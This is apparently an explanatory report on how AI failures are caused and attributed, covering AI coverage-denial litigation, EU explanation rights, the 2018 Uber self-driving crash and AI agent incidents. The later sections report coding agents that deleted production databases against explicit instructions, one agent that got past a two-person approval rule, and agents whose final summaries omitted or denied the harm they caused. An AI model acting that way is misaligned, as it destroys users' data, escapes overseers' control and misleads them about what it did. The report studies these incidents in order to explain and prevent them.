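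On 13 February 2025, the court dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of seven disputed categories, at least in part (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). That order does not decide who is right (HMP Global, *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers*, 2026). In August, the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the patients' filing, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

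### What EU law requires

Several EU laws give people a right to an explanation or a human review, but they cover different decisions and start at different times.

| Law | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, and generally requires human review on request where it allows them | May 2018 |
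| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and essential services | Duties of providers and deployers, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation, human intervention and review of automated credit checks | 20 November 2026 |
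| Platform Work Directive | A human must take or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output (*EU AI Act Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system must be on the act's list of high-risk uses.

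It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. In 2026, an amending law postponed most duties for high-risk systems, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the new timetable. Article 86 was not postponed, so it seems to have applied since 2 August. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the law did postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

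The credit rules are more generous, letting consumers demand an explanation, give their own view, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*. Platform workers may have to wait for their rules to be implemented. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, describes slow progress across the EU, with the main Czech provisions expected only in January 2027.

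A duty to explain would have helped Dutch parents who lost their allowances without being told why. But the rights to an explanation and to a review of a credit decision depend on the affected person asking. The platform rules apply without a request, so they could catch errors that workers never contest.

### What appeals miss

Appealing takes time, documents and sometimes a lawyer. Someone with an even chance of recovering $500 would gain $250 on average, so an appeal that costs them $300 isn't worth it. A system that makes many small mistakes may therefore attract very few appeals, even if the total harm is large. Simpler forms and free advice would help, but even if they raised the appeal rate in the earlier example from 2% to 20%, 4,000 of the 5,000 errors would still go uncontested.

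People also rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour. After the Dutch scandal, the finance ministry paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials, according to sources cited by the newspaper NRC (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If so, the payments totalled at least €600 million. In Michigan, auditors found at least $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments from the pandemic (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments, audit says*). An agency that learned only from appeals would find reasons to become more lenient but none to become stricter, and the reverse is true of one that learned only from overpayments.

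An appeal that reaches a reviewer can still fail because of automation bias. In the example, if reviewers confirmed 40% of the 100 wrong decisions that people contested, only 60 errors would surface, and the agency would record the other 40 as correct decisions confirmed on review. Reviewers are more likely to find an error if they have evidence that the system lacked, such as weekly payslips.

Regular checks of randomly chosen decisions, including approvals, avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on anyone complaining. They take staff time and need reviewers who can find out whether a decision was right, which is impossible for some refused loans. In Michigan, they would have taken little time. If MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time from the start, someone who checked ten random accusations against weekly wage records in October 2013 would have had an 85% chance of finding at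 least nine of them false.

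## Is the cause in the technology, the operator or the organisation?

People can attribute an AI failure to the software, to the person supervising it, or to the company and the authorities that let it operate. Their choice affects what they repair and whom they punish. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Investigators documented the crash in unusual detail at each of these levels.

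### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling through Tempe at about 44 miles per hour. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

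| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
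| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It couldn't detect movement from a single position, so it treated the object as stationary or predicted its path from its type. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked them steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

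The software also held off braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Uber wanted the delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms and give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent the collision after the delay, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

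When that second began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. With the braking ability that police measured, it would have stopped from that speed in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might have narrowly avoided hitting her, and braking after a short delay would at least have made the impact much slower.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo which system should take priority, so by December 2018 both could run together.

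Vasquez had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

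### Uber's and Arizona's decisions

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator no longer had a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or objected to them watching a television show.

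The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months before the crash.

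Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as its safety manager. The division used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but it had not designed its software to anticipate such pedestrians.

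Companies that tested in Arizona with a person on board had to obey existing laws, but they didn't need to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. California required a permit and could ask for more documents before granting one. At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. By November 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona had still not tightened its rules by then.

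The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

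Several of these factors each pass the counterfactual test. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and so, according to the simulations, would Volvo's braking system or better tracking software. A fault tree would join these failures with an AND gate, because the death required all of them. The NTSB identified the last defence that failed when it named one of them as the probable cause, but it did not measure how much each factor contributed.

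### Who faced charges

The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019), a law firm, points out that the office gave no further reasons. *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reports that the office did recommend that the police investigate Vasquez further.

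Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023).

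Fox News reports that her lawyers had argued she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show was playing. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data contradict this. If her lawyers were right, part of the distraction came from a tool her employer provided, but she pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide.

### Five accounts of the same crash

An engineer looking for technical faults would start with the tracking software and the braking rule. If the fault is there, the crash will recur in the same circumstances until somebody corrects it, so the remedy is to correct it and run the scenario again. Uber did this in a simulation with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, passing a test based on a known crash can be much easier than avoiding an unfamiliar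 one.

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work, and others are latent conditions. The remedy is to find those conditions before an accident and to keep enough layers. If three independent layers each miss one hazard in ten, one hazard in 1,000 gets past all three. Removing two of the layers raises that to one in ten. Uber removed two layers when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking and stopped using a second operator. Its remaining layers also weren't independent, because the braking rule relied on the operator to act during the one-second delay.

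In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and whose processes leave little time to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions. He recommended simplifying such systems, building in more slack, or abandoning the most dangerous ones.

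The conflict between the two radars resembles the interactions Perrow had in mind, but the crash as a whole fits his theory less well, because pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and operators using phones were familiar problems. Still, Uber's later decision to test at no more than 25 miles per hour matches his advice about slack. A car at that speed takes 1.8 times as long to cover a given distance as one at 44 miles per hour, and needs about a third of the distance to brake.

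The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In the model she set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), each level of a system imposes limits on the level below and needs feedback on whether those limits work. A regulator controls a company, managers control operators, and an operator controls a machine. In this model, accidents can happen even when no component breaks, if a controller is wrong about the state of what it controls. Uber's software reported no fault on the night of the crash. Its braking rule depended on an attentive operator, but the software had no way to check whether Vasquez was watching, and her supervisors weren't checking either. Leveson's remedy is to add the missing limits and feedback. Uber later installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

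Carl Macrae (2022) studied this crash using the public investigation reports. He gave a sociotechnical explanation, which locates causes in the interaction of technology, people, organisations and rules. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that he identified 24 sources of risk and grouped them as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Epistemic sources concern what people know and fail to know, and Uber's unwatched recordings would be an example. If Macrae is right, similar sources of risk should appear in AI systems unrelated to cars, and developers should look for them before an accident. Richards and colleagues point out that few incidents could be studied this way, because most have no official investigation.

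### Do sociotechnical explanations explain too much?

Critics can object that sociotechnical explanations depend on hindsight. Other young companies may also have lacked a safety department without harming anyone, and the NTSB did not compare Uber with any of them.

For some factors, though, the evidence predates the crash. Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using phones, so it knew that its supervision depended on people who sometimes broke the rules. The objection is stronger against the NTSB's conclusion that Uber had an "inadequate safety culture", which it based partly on failings that had no effect on the crash. For example, Uber had not tested Vasquez for drugs, but the NTSB found that impairment played no part.

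The approach also gives investigators no rule for where to stop. Uber decided to use one operator because it wanted to run more cars, and it may have wanted more cars because of competition with other companies. Even the landscaping may have contributed, since brick paving on the central reservation looked like a path leading to the road. The city replaced the paving with rocks after the crash, though the NTSB does not list it as a cause. Defenders of the approach can reply that technical explanations have no set stopping point either. Investigators could stop at the wrong classification, the rule that discarded earlier positions, or the engineers' reasons for writing that rule. The usual limit is what someone could and should have changed, and it works equally well for both kinds of explanation.

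A third objection is that such explanations are hard to test, because almost any outcome can be made to fit them. A company with a poor safety culture and no accidents can be called lucky, and after an accident a seemingly good culture can be judged worse than it looked. Uber's improvements don't show whether the explanation is right, because the company changed its software, staffing, cameras and management at about the same time. But researchers can test parts of the explanation. They could randomly assign one or two operators to cars on a closed course and measure how often they miss a hazard. They could also ask inspectors to rate companies now and compare the ratings with later accident rates.

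Organisational explanations may also be harder to act on. Uber corrected its tracking software within months but expected its new safety management system to take four to five years. Some organisational remedies, however, were as quick as the technical ones. By December 2018 Uber had brought back the second operator, who might notice hazards that no engineer had thought of.

The objections justify asking anyone who blames an organisation to name a specific decision and say how a different one would have changed the outcome. The claim that Uber removed the second operator and did not watch the recordings meets that standard, unlike the claim that Uber had a poor safety culture.

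### Do technical explanations explain enough?

A purely technical explanation has the opposite weakness, because whether a design is safe can depend on the people around it. The one-second delay in braking was a reasonable precaution against false alarms if an operator was watching the road, but it was deadly otherwise. Reading the code alone would not reveal whether anyone was watching, or why a car with known limitations was on a public road at 44 miles per hour with one unsupervised employee.

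Correcting one fault also leaves undiscovered faults in place. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so it judged Uber by how well its other safeguards limited the consequences. If Uber had only changed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, the next unfamiliar object could have led to a similar crash.

Engineers can reasonably reply that a management failure injures a pedestrian only through some physical process, and that blocking that process works whatever the managers' attitudes are. In Volvo's simulations, automatic braking protected Herzberg even though the driver did nothing. A technical repair also works at times when an operator may be tired, while organisational remedies often depend on people remaining careful.

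Technical and organisational analysis conflict only if an investigator has to choose between them. Technical analysis is better at showing what to change in the car that crashed, but it reveals much less about which other faults the company will miss. To learn that, an investigator has to examine how the company looks for faults. Examining only the operator reveals the least, because anyone who replaced Vasquez would still have been working alone on long monitoring shifts, with a camera that nobody monitored.

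### Many hands

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several parties divide work in a way that leaves no one clearly answerable for a risk or a harm. It can cause a failure because each party relies on another to prevent it. It also makes it harder to find anyone who will explain the failure, pay for it and fix it afterwards.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum argued that when "many hands" build a computer system, a harmful result may not correspond to any one person's decision. She identified three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it.

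American road safety law had a similar gap before the Tempe crash. NHTSA regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. The NTSB observed that when a car drives itself under human supervision, it may not be immediately clear who is in control. Arizona could regard the software as a federal matter, while NHTSA left the conditions for testing on public roads largely to the states. Neither had examined Uber's plan for keeping its operators attentive.

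Contracts can create the same gap. A developer's licence may require the customer to test the software for its own purposes, while the customer buys it on the strength of the developer's tests. Suppose a company with sole responsibility for a necessary test has a 90% chance of running it. If two companies each expect the other to run it, and each independently has only a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody runs it rises from 10% to 25%. The problem can also arise if several laboratories share an outside evaluator and each assumes the evaluator has checked more than it has. A contract is safer if it names one party for each test and requires that party to show the other the results.

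After a failure, each party can blame another. When a study found that Epic's sepsis model performed worse than advertised, a company spokesperson noted that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. In another case that Richards and colleagues describe, journalists accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles credited to invented, AI-generated authors. Its publisher replied that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. Air Canada went further and argued that it was not liable for its own website's chatbot.

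Responsibility can also fall on one person who had only partial control. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system and the company behind it.

The Tempe case fits her description in that Vasquez was the only one to face criminal charges. But Vasquez had more control than the term may suggest. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, which was her main task, and she had broken a rule that she knew. Uber also faced some consequences, as it settled with the family and lost permission to test in Arizona. The criminal process can still be criticised for examining her conduct at length while dismissing the company's in a letter that gave no reasons.

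Operators don't always get the blame. Richards and colleagues found that when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists tended to criticise Tesla rather than the driver. The study doesn't establish why, but it may be because a repeated, recognisable type of crash is harder to blame on one careless person.

### How companies respond

Richards and colleagues studied how developers, deployers and others respond after a failure, using all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and 4,743 associated reports. The developer and the deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents, and in almost 45% they were the same organisation. Neither was known in 9.4%, and four in five of those involved deepfakes.

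The database's editors began marking official responses in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong so that others could learn from it. By 2025 they had marked 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read them and found that only five were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. One of these was Microsoft's statement about Tay, the chatbot that users baited into racist remarks. The other reports were mostly reactions from victims, parents or politicians, or comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained. None of the five official statements gave enough technical detail for another developer to learn much.

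Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable responsible party doesn't make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with marked responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with marked responses. That works out at a response rate of roughly 4% for the first group and 15% for the second.

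These rates are weak evidence about companies, however, because nearly all the marked reports came from someone other than the company or only quoted it indirectly. Anonymous deepfakes have no identified maker who could issue a statement, so their 15% rate consists of public reactions. Companies may also have responded in recall notices or court filings that nobody added to the database. The count of five official statements is more informative, although it also covers only what a small group of editors collected and marked.

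Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language models, but several when the companies had deployed similar systems themselves. This may reflect the problem of many hands, with the involvement of a second company making it easier for the technology company to stay silent. It could also mean that journalists put their questions to the business whose name was on the product.

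## Do AI agents fail for the same reasons as earlier systems?

AI agents mostly fail for the same reasons as earlier systems, such as unrestricted permissions and untested conditions. But many of the systems in earlier incidents produced a score, a text or a recommendation that a person then acted on, whereas an agent acts directly through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. An agent can therefore delete a company's database by mistake before anyone has reviewed the action.

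### Twelve failure modes, two levels of autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, selected 695 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They coded 453 as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent made decisions and acted on them while the person only delegated, approved or watched.

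The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, or ways that the interaction between a person and an agent breaks down. Some occur while the agent is working, for example when the user can't see what it is doing. Others occur after an error, such as when a stop command has no effect. The rest develop over time, as when an agent keeps a permission granted for an earlier task.

All 12 failure modes appeared at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected error was typically a flawed document. For example, Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department, and an outside academic noticed after publication that it contained invented references. At high autonomy, an app-building agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went live with the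 flaw.

This doesn't show that agents have no failures of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the modes from mostly low-autonomy incidents. Some modes are also very broad. "Boundary violation" covers both an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot and an agent that bought a dozen eggs when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. The modes also describe how people lost control but don't explain why the agent acted as it did.

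In 60 incidents, somebody could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it. The AI system had high autonomy in 54 of them, although high-autonomy incidents make up only 35% of the collection. This makes sense because an agent that doesn't wait for a person can finish before the person reacts. But the researchers warn against reading their counts of public reports as rates. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may be due to the age of the products rather than their autonomy.

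### Replit, PocketOS and Kiro

In July 2025, a company founder repeatedly told Replit's coding agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the company's production database, which its live service depended on. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

According to Wang and colleagues, a Cursor coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and every backup stored at the same level. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes. It used an access token issued for managing internet domains, which also allowed its holder to delete production data. The deletion took about nine seconds, too little time for a supervisor to read, understand and cancel the command.

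The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". This confession is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible one without access to the causes of its earlier behaviour. The token's permissions are a better explanation, since the command would have failed without them.

The third case is disputed. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, used Kiro, the company's own coding agent. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that Kiro had caused an outage. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, inherited the engineer's elevated access, got past a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and decided to delete and recreate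 the environment.

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for analysing cloud costs, in one region, and that no customer had enquired about it. The region was in mainland China, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon called the report of a second such event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

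The OECD's machine-written entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) reports Amazon's explanation but classifies the event as an AI malfunction. If the press account of the deletion is right, both explanations pass the counterfactual test, because either narrower permissions or an agent that repaired the bug without deleting anything would have prevented the outage. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That may be true, but it doesn't show that an engineer fixing the bug would have chosen to delete the whole environment.

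Amazon has since required a second person to review production access, which makes sense whichever explanation is correct. Its online shop has been more willing to name AI as a factor. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an internal briefing note about later outages there listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards.

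### Rebuilding an incident to test its cause

Arguments like the one over Kiro are hard to settle from reports. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a different group, built a system called ROGUE-AI that tests such explanations by experiment. For the Replit incident, it works like this:

1. Language models search for reports and compare each with the most detailed source they can find. Out of 253 incident records, 76 needed correcting and two contradicted their sources.
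2. A model turns the report into a causal claim with five parts. The task is to fix a broken search function during a ban on code changes. The environment is a software project, and the hazard in it is a set of tests that uses the production database. The action is running those tests, and the harm is the loss of 1,206 records.
3. Another model builds this situation offline, together with a matched control that is the same except for the hazard. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.
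4. A script that behaves recklessly has to cause the harm in the rebuilt incident and never in the control. A model from another company also reviews the build.
5. Five models attempt the task in both versions, usually three times each. Ordinary code then checks whether the records still exist, because agents' own reports are unreliable.

The experiment estimates the effect of the hazard on a given model:

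effect = P(harm | do(hazard)) − P(harm | do(no hazard))

Here "do" means the experimenters set the condition themselves. Incident databases can't provide the second term because they contain no matching cases without the hazard.

The researchers made 108 replications of 96 incidents. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present and in at most 1% of control sessions. For the Replit incident, it occurred in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is much stronger evidence of causation than any count of press reports, at least for the rebuilt situations. It is less certain how closely those situations resemble the original incidents, because reports leave out many details and the builders had to fill the gaps.

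In the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused the reported harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Older or weaker models caused it in another 23 without any changes to the replication. A further 16 reproduced the harm after the builders adjusted them, for example by allowing the agent more steps, and the remaining 12 never did. The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, includes the results from older or weaker models and from the adjusted versions.

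A version of the Kiro outage is among the 12 that no model repeated. That doesn't rule out Kiro as a cause, because the public reports describe the deletion but very little of what the agent had read and done before it.

### How far to trust the replications

The researchers ran each model only three times per condition. Even if a model caused harm in all three sessions with the hazard and in none of the three control sessions, a split that extreme would occur by chance one time in 20. They therefore pooled the five models, but 15 sessions without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. To check their results, they ran the 15 replications that their paper discusses by name 30 more times with one model, GPT-5.6-luna. It again caused harm in every replication where it had done so before, and in none of the others.

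The result for a single incident can also depend on which model rebuilds it. When another model built its own versions of 11 incidents from the same records, the two sets had similar overall rates of harm, but their results on whether the harm recurred matched for only six of the 11 incidents.

Language models also labelled each incident's cause and whether an attacker was involved. One of the researchers read 30 incidents and agreed with all the labels. A third model labelled 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and it agreed with them about attackers in 66 cases and about the root cause in 55. The figures on attackers are therefore more reliable than the shares for each cause.

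### Does the environment matter more than the model?

In ROGUE-AI, differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. The researchers conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task.

Such percentages depend on the models and incidents chosen for comparison. Suppose two similar models each cause harm in 80% of sessions in two rebuilt incidents, and never in two others. The incidents then explain all the variance and the models none. If a weaker model that causes harm in 80% of sessions in all four incidents is added, the share explained by the incidents falls to 50%, even though the incidents are the same. The models then explain 25%, and particular combinations of model and incident explain the rest.

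The five models in the study are close in generation, and the calculation excludes the weaker models that repeated 23 more incidents. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five others. That comparison leaves out 30 replications in which a safety filter returned empty replies.

Two replications left the model little choice, because a malicious mail server copied every message and so sending any email counted as harm. The Replit result, by contrast, depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records, even in 60 additional sessions, and GPT-5.6-sol didn't delete them in its three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted them in one of three sessions. Most of the deletions must therefore have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

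Given this finding, a company choosing among similar current models will probably reduce accidental harm more by changing what the agent can access than by switching models, though better models may still help.

### Warnings that name the hazard

If an agent causes harm partly because it doesn't recognise a hazard, pointing the hazard out should help. To test this, the researchers took the replications that each model had repeated most often and added a note after every tool output. In the Replit case, they wrote that the tests would delete the production database.

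| What the agent received | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| No added note | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| The user's rule, repeated | 67% to 80% |
| A note naming the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note naming the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

Extra text alone, in the form of a neutral note, made little difference. The full warning worked best with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which then caused harm in one of 40 sessions. At least one other model still caused harm in well over half of sessions. In some sessions, Gemini and DeepSeek took the harmful step even when the latest tool output had revealed the hazard.

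A company can add such a warning only if it already knows about the hazard. The researchers knew what to write because the incident had already happened. For known hazards, such as commands that delete data, a company could also block the command or require approval, which doesn't depend on the model following a warning.

### Harm without an attacker

ROGUE-AI found 72 incidents of actual harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of them had no attacker, although much research on agent security concerns prompt injection and other attacks. In those 62, the agent was usually doing its task when it acted on the wrong database, folder or account, or took a drastic step that nobody had required it to confirm. There was disagreement about whether six of the incidents had an attacker, but even if all six did, 56 of the 72 would still have had none.

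*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. In 81 of them, a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of these 81, 34 (42%) were failures without an attacker, compared with 86% in the ROGUE-AI sample. Definitions probably explain part of the gap, because ROGUE-AI leaves out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and counts ten attack campaigns separately from the 72 harms. The registry's compilers searched more security sources, and they work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose.

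Accidents account for a large part of the recorded harm in both catalogues, and attack-based tests miss them. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test, involve an attacker's instruction.

The registry also shows how easily one could draw the wrong conclusion about autonomy. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records involving simple assistants and in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. Dividing the same records by how they became public changes the picture:

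| How the event became public | Assistant | Needs approval | Partly autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness reported to the maker | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
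| All records | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |

The share of records involving real harm is low for assistants, mainly because researchers reported many of their weaknesses before anyone was harmed. When there was no attacker, nearly every record involves real harm at every level of autonomy, because accidents that harm nobody rarely become public. The registry therefore can't show whether greater autonomy makes harm more likely.

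### Old causes with direct access

The three deletions have close counterparts among earlier failures.

**Excess permissions** resemble the use of a system beyond its validated purpose. The PocketOS token was issued for managing domains, and Northpointe built COMPAS for supervising offenders, but nothing prevented a more dangerous use of either. Agents make the problem worse because they can try whatever access they find. In the Kiro case, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the agent acted with the engineer's authority, so the rule requiring two people didn't stop it.

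**Shared environments** are an ordinary engineering fault, like the old function that Knight Capital left on its servers. Running tests is harmless in most software projects, so an agent that does it automatically will usually be right. But if a project's tests use the live database, running them destroys data. This is also a kind of distribution shift, and trying the agent on a thousand well-organised projects wouldn't reveal it.

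Irreversible actions by AI agents leave a supervisor even less time to intervene than a driver has in a failed handoff from an automated car. Approval requests can restore that time, but people who approve nearly everything may approve a harmful deletion too. A delay before an action becomes permanent is often a better safeguard. If a hosting company keeps deleted databases for a week, a customer can recover the next morning from a mistaken deletion that took nine seconds. Google's Antigravity agent deleted one user's entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, so the user couldn't restore the files from there.

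*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the information the agent receives and its tools; the paper gives excessive tool access as an example. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. In the PocketOS case, the token was a contextual factor, and using it to delete production data during a staging task was a cognitive error. It isn't clear from the public account whether training or the surrounding software made that error more likely.

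To determine whether an AI agent failed for the same reasons as earlier systems, investigators would need the records that Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep, including the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, every tool call and the exact model version. Investigators need to treat the reasoning with caution because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. An agent's closing summary is even less reliable. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, Gemini's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

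Companies may also delete logs before they discover a failure. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, and could find it only because it still had the records.

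## Will the same causes operate in more capable systems?

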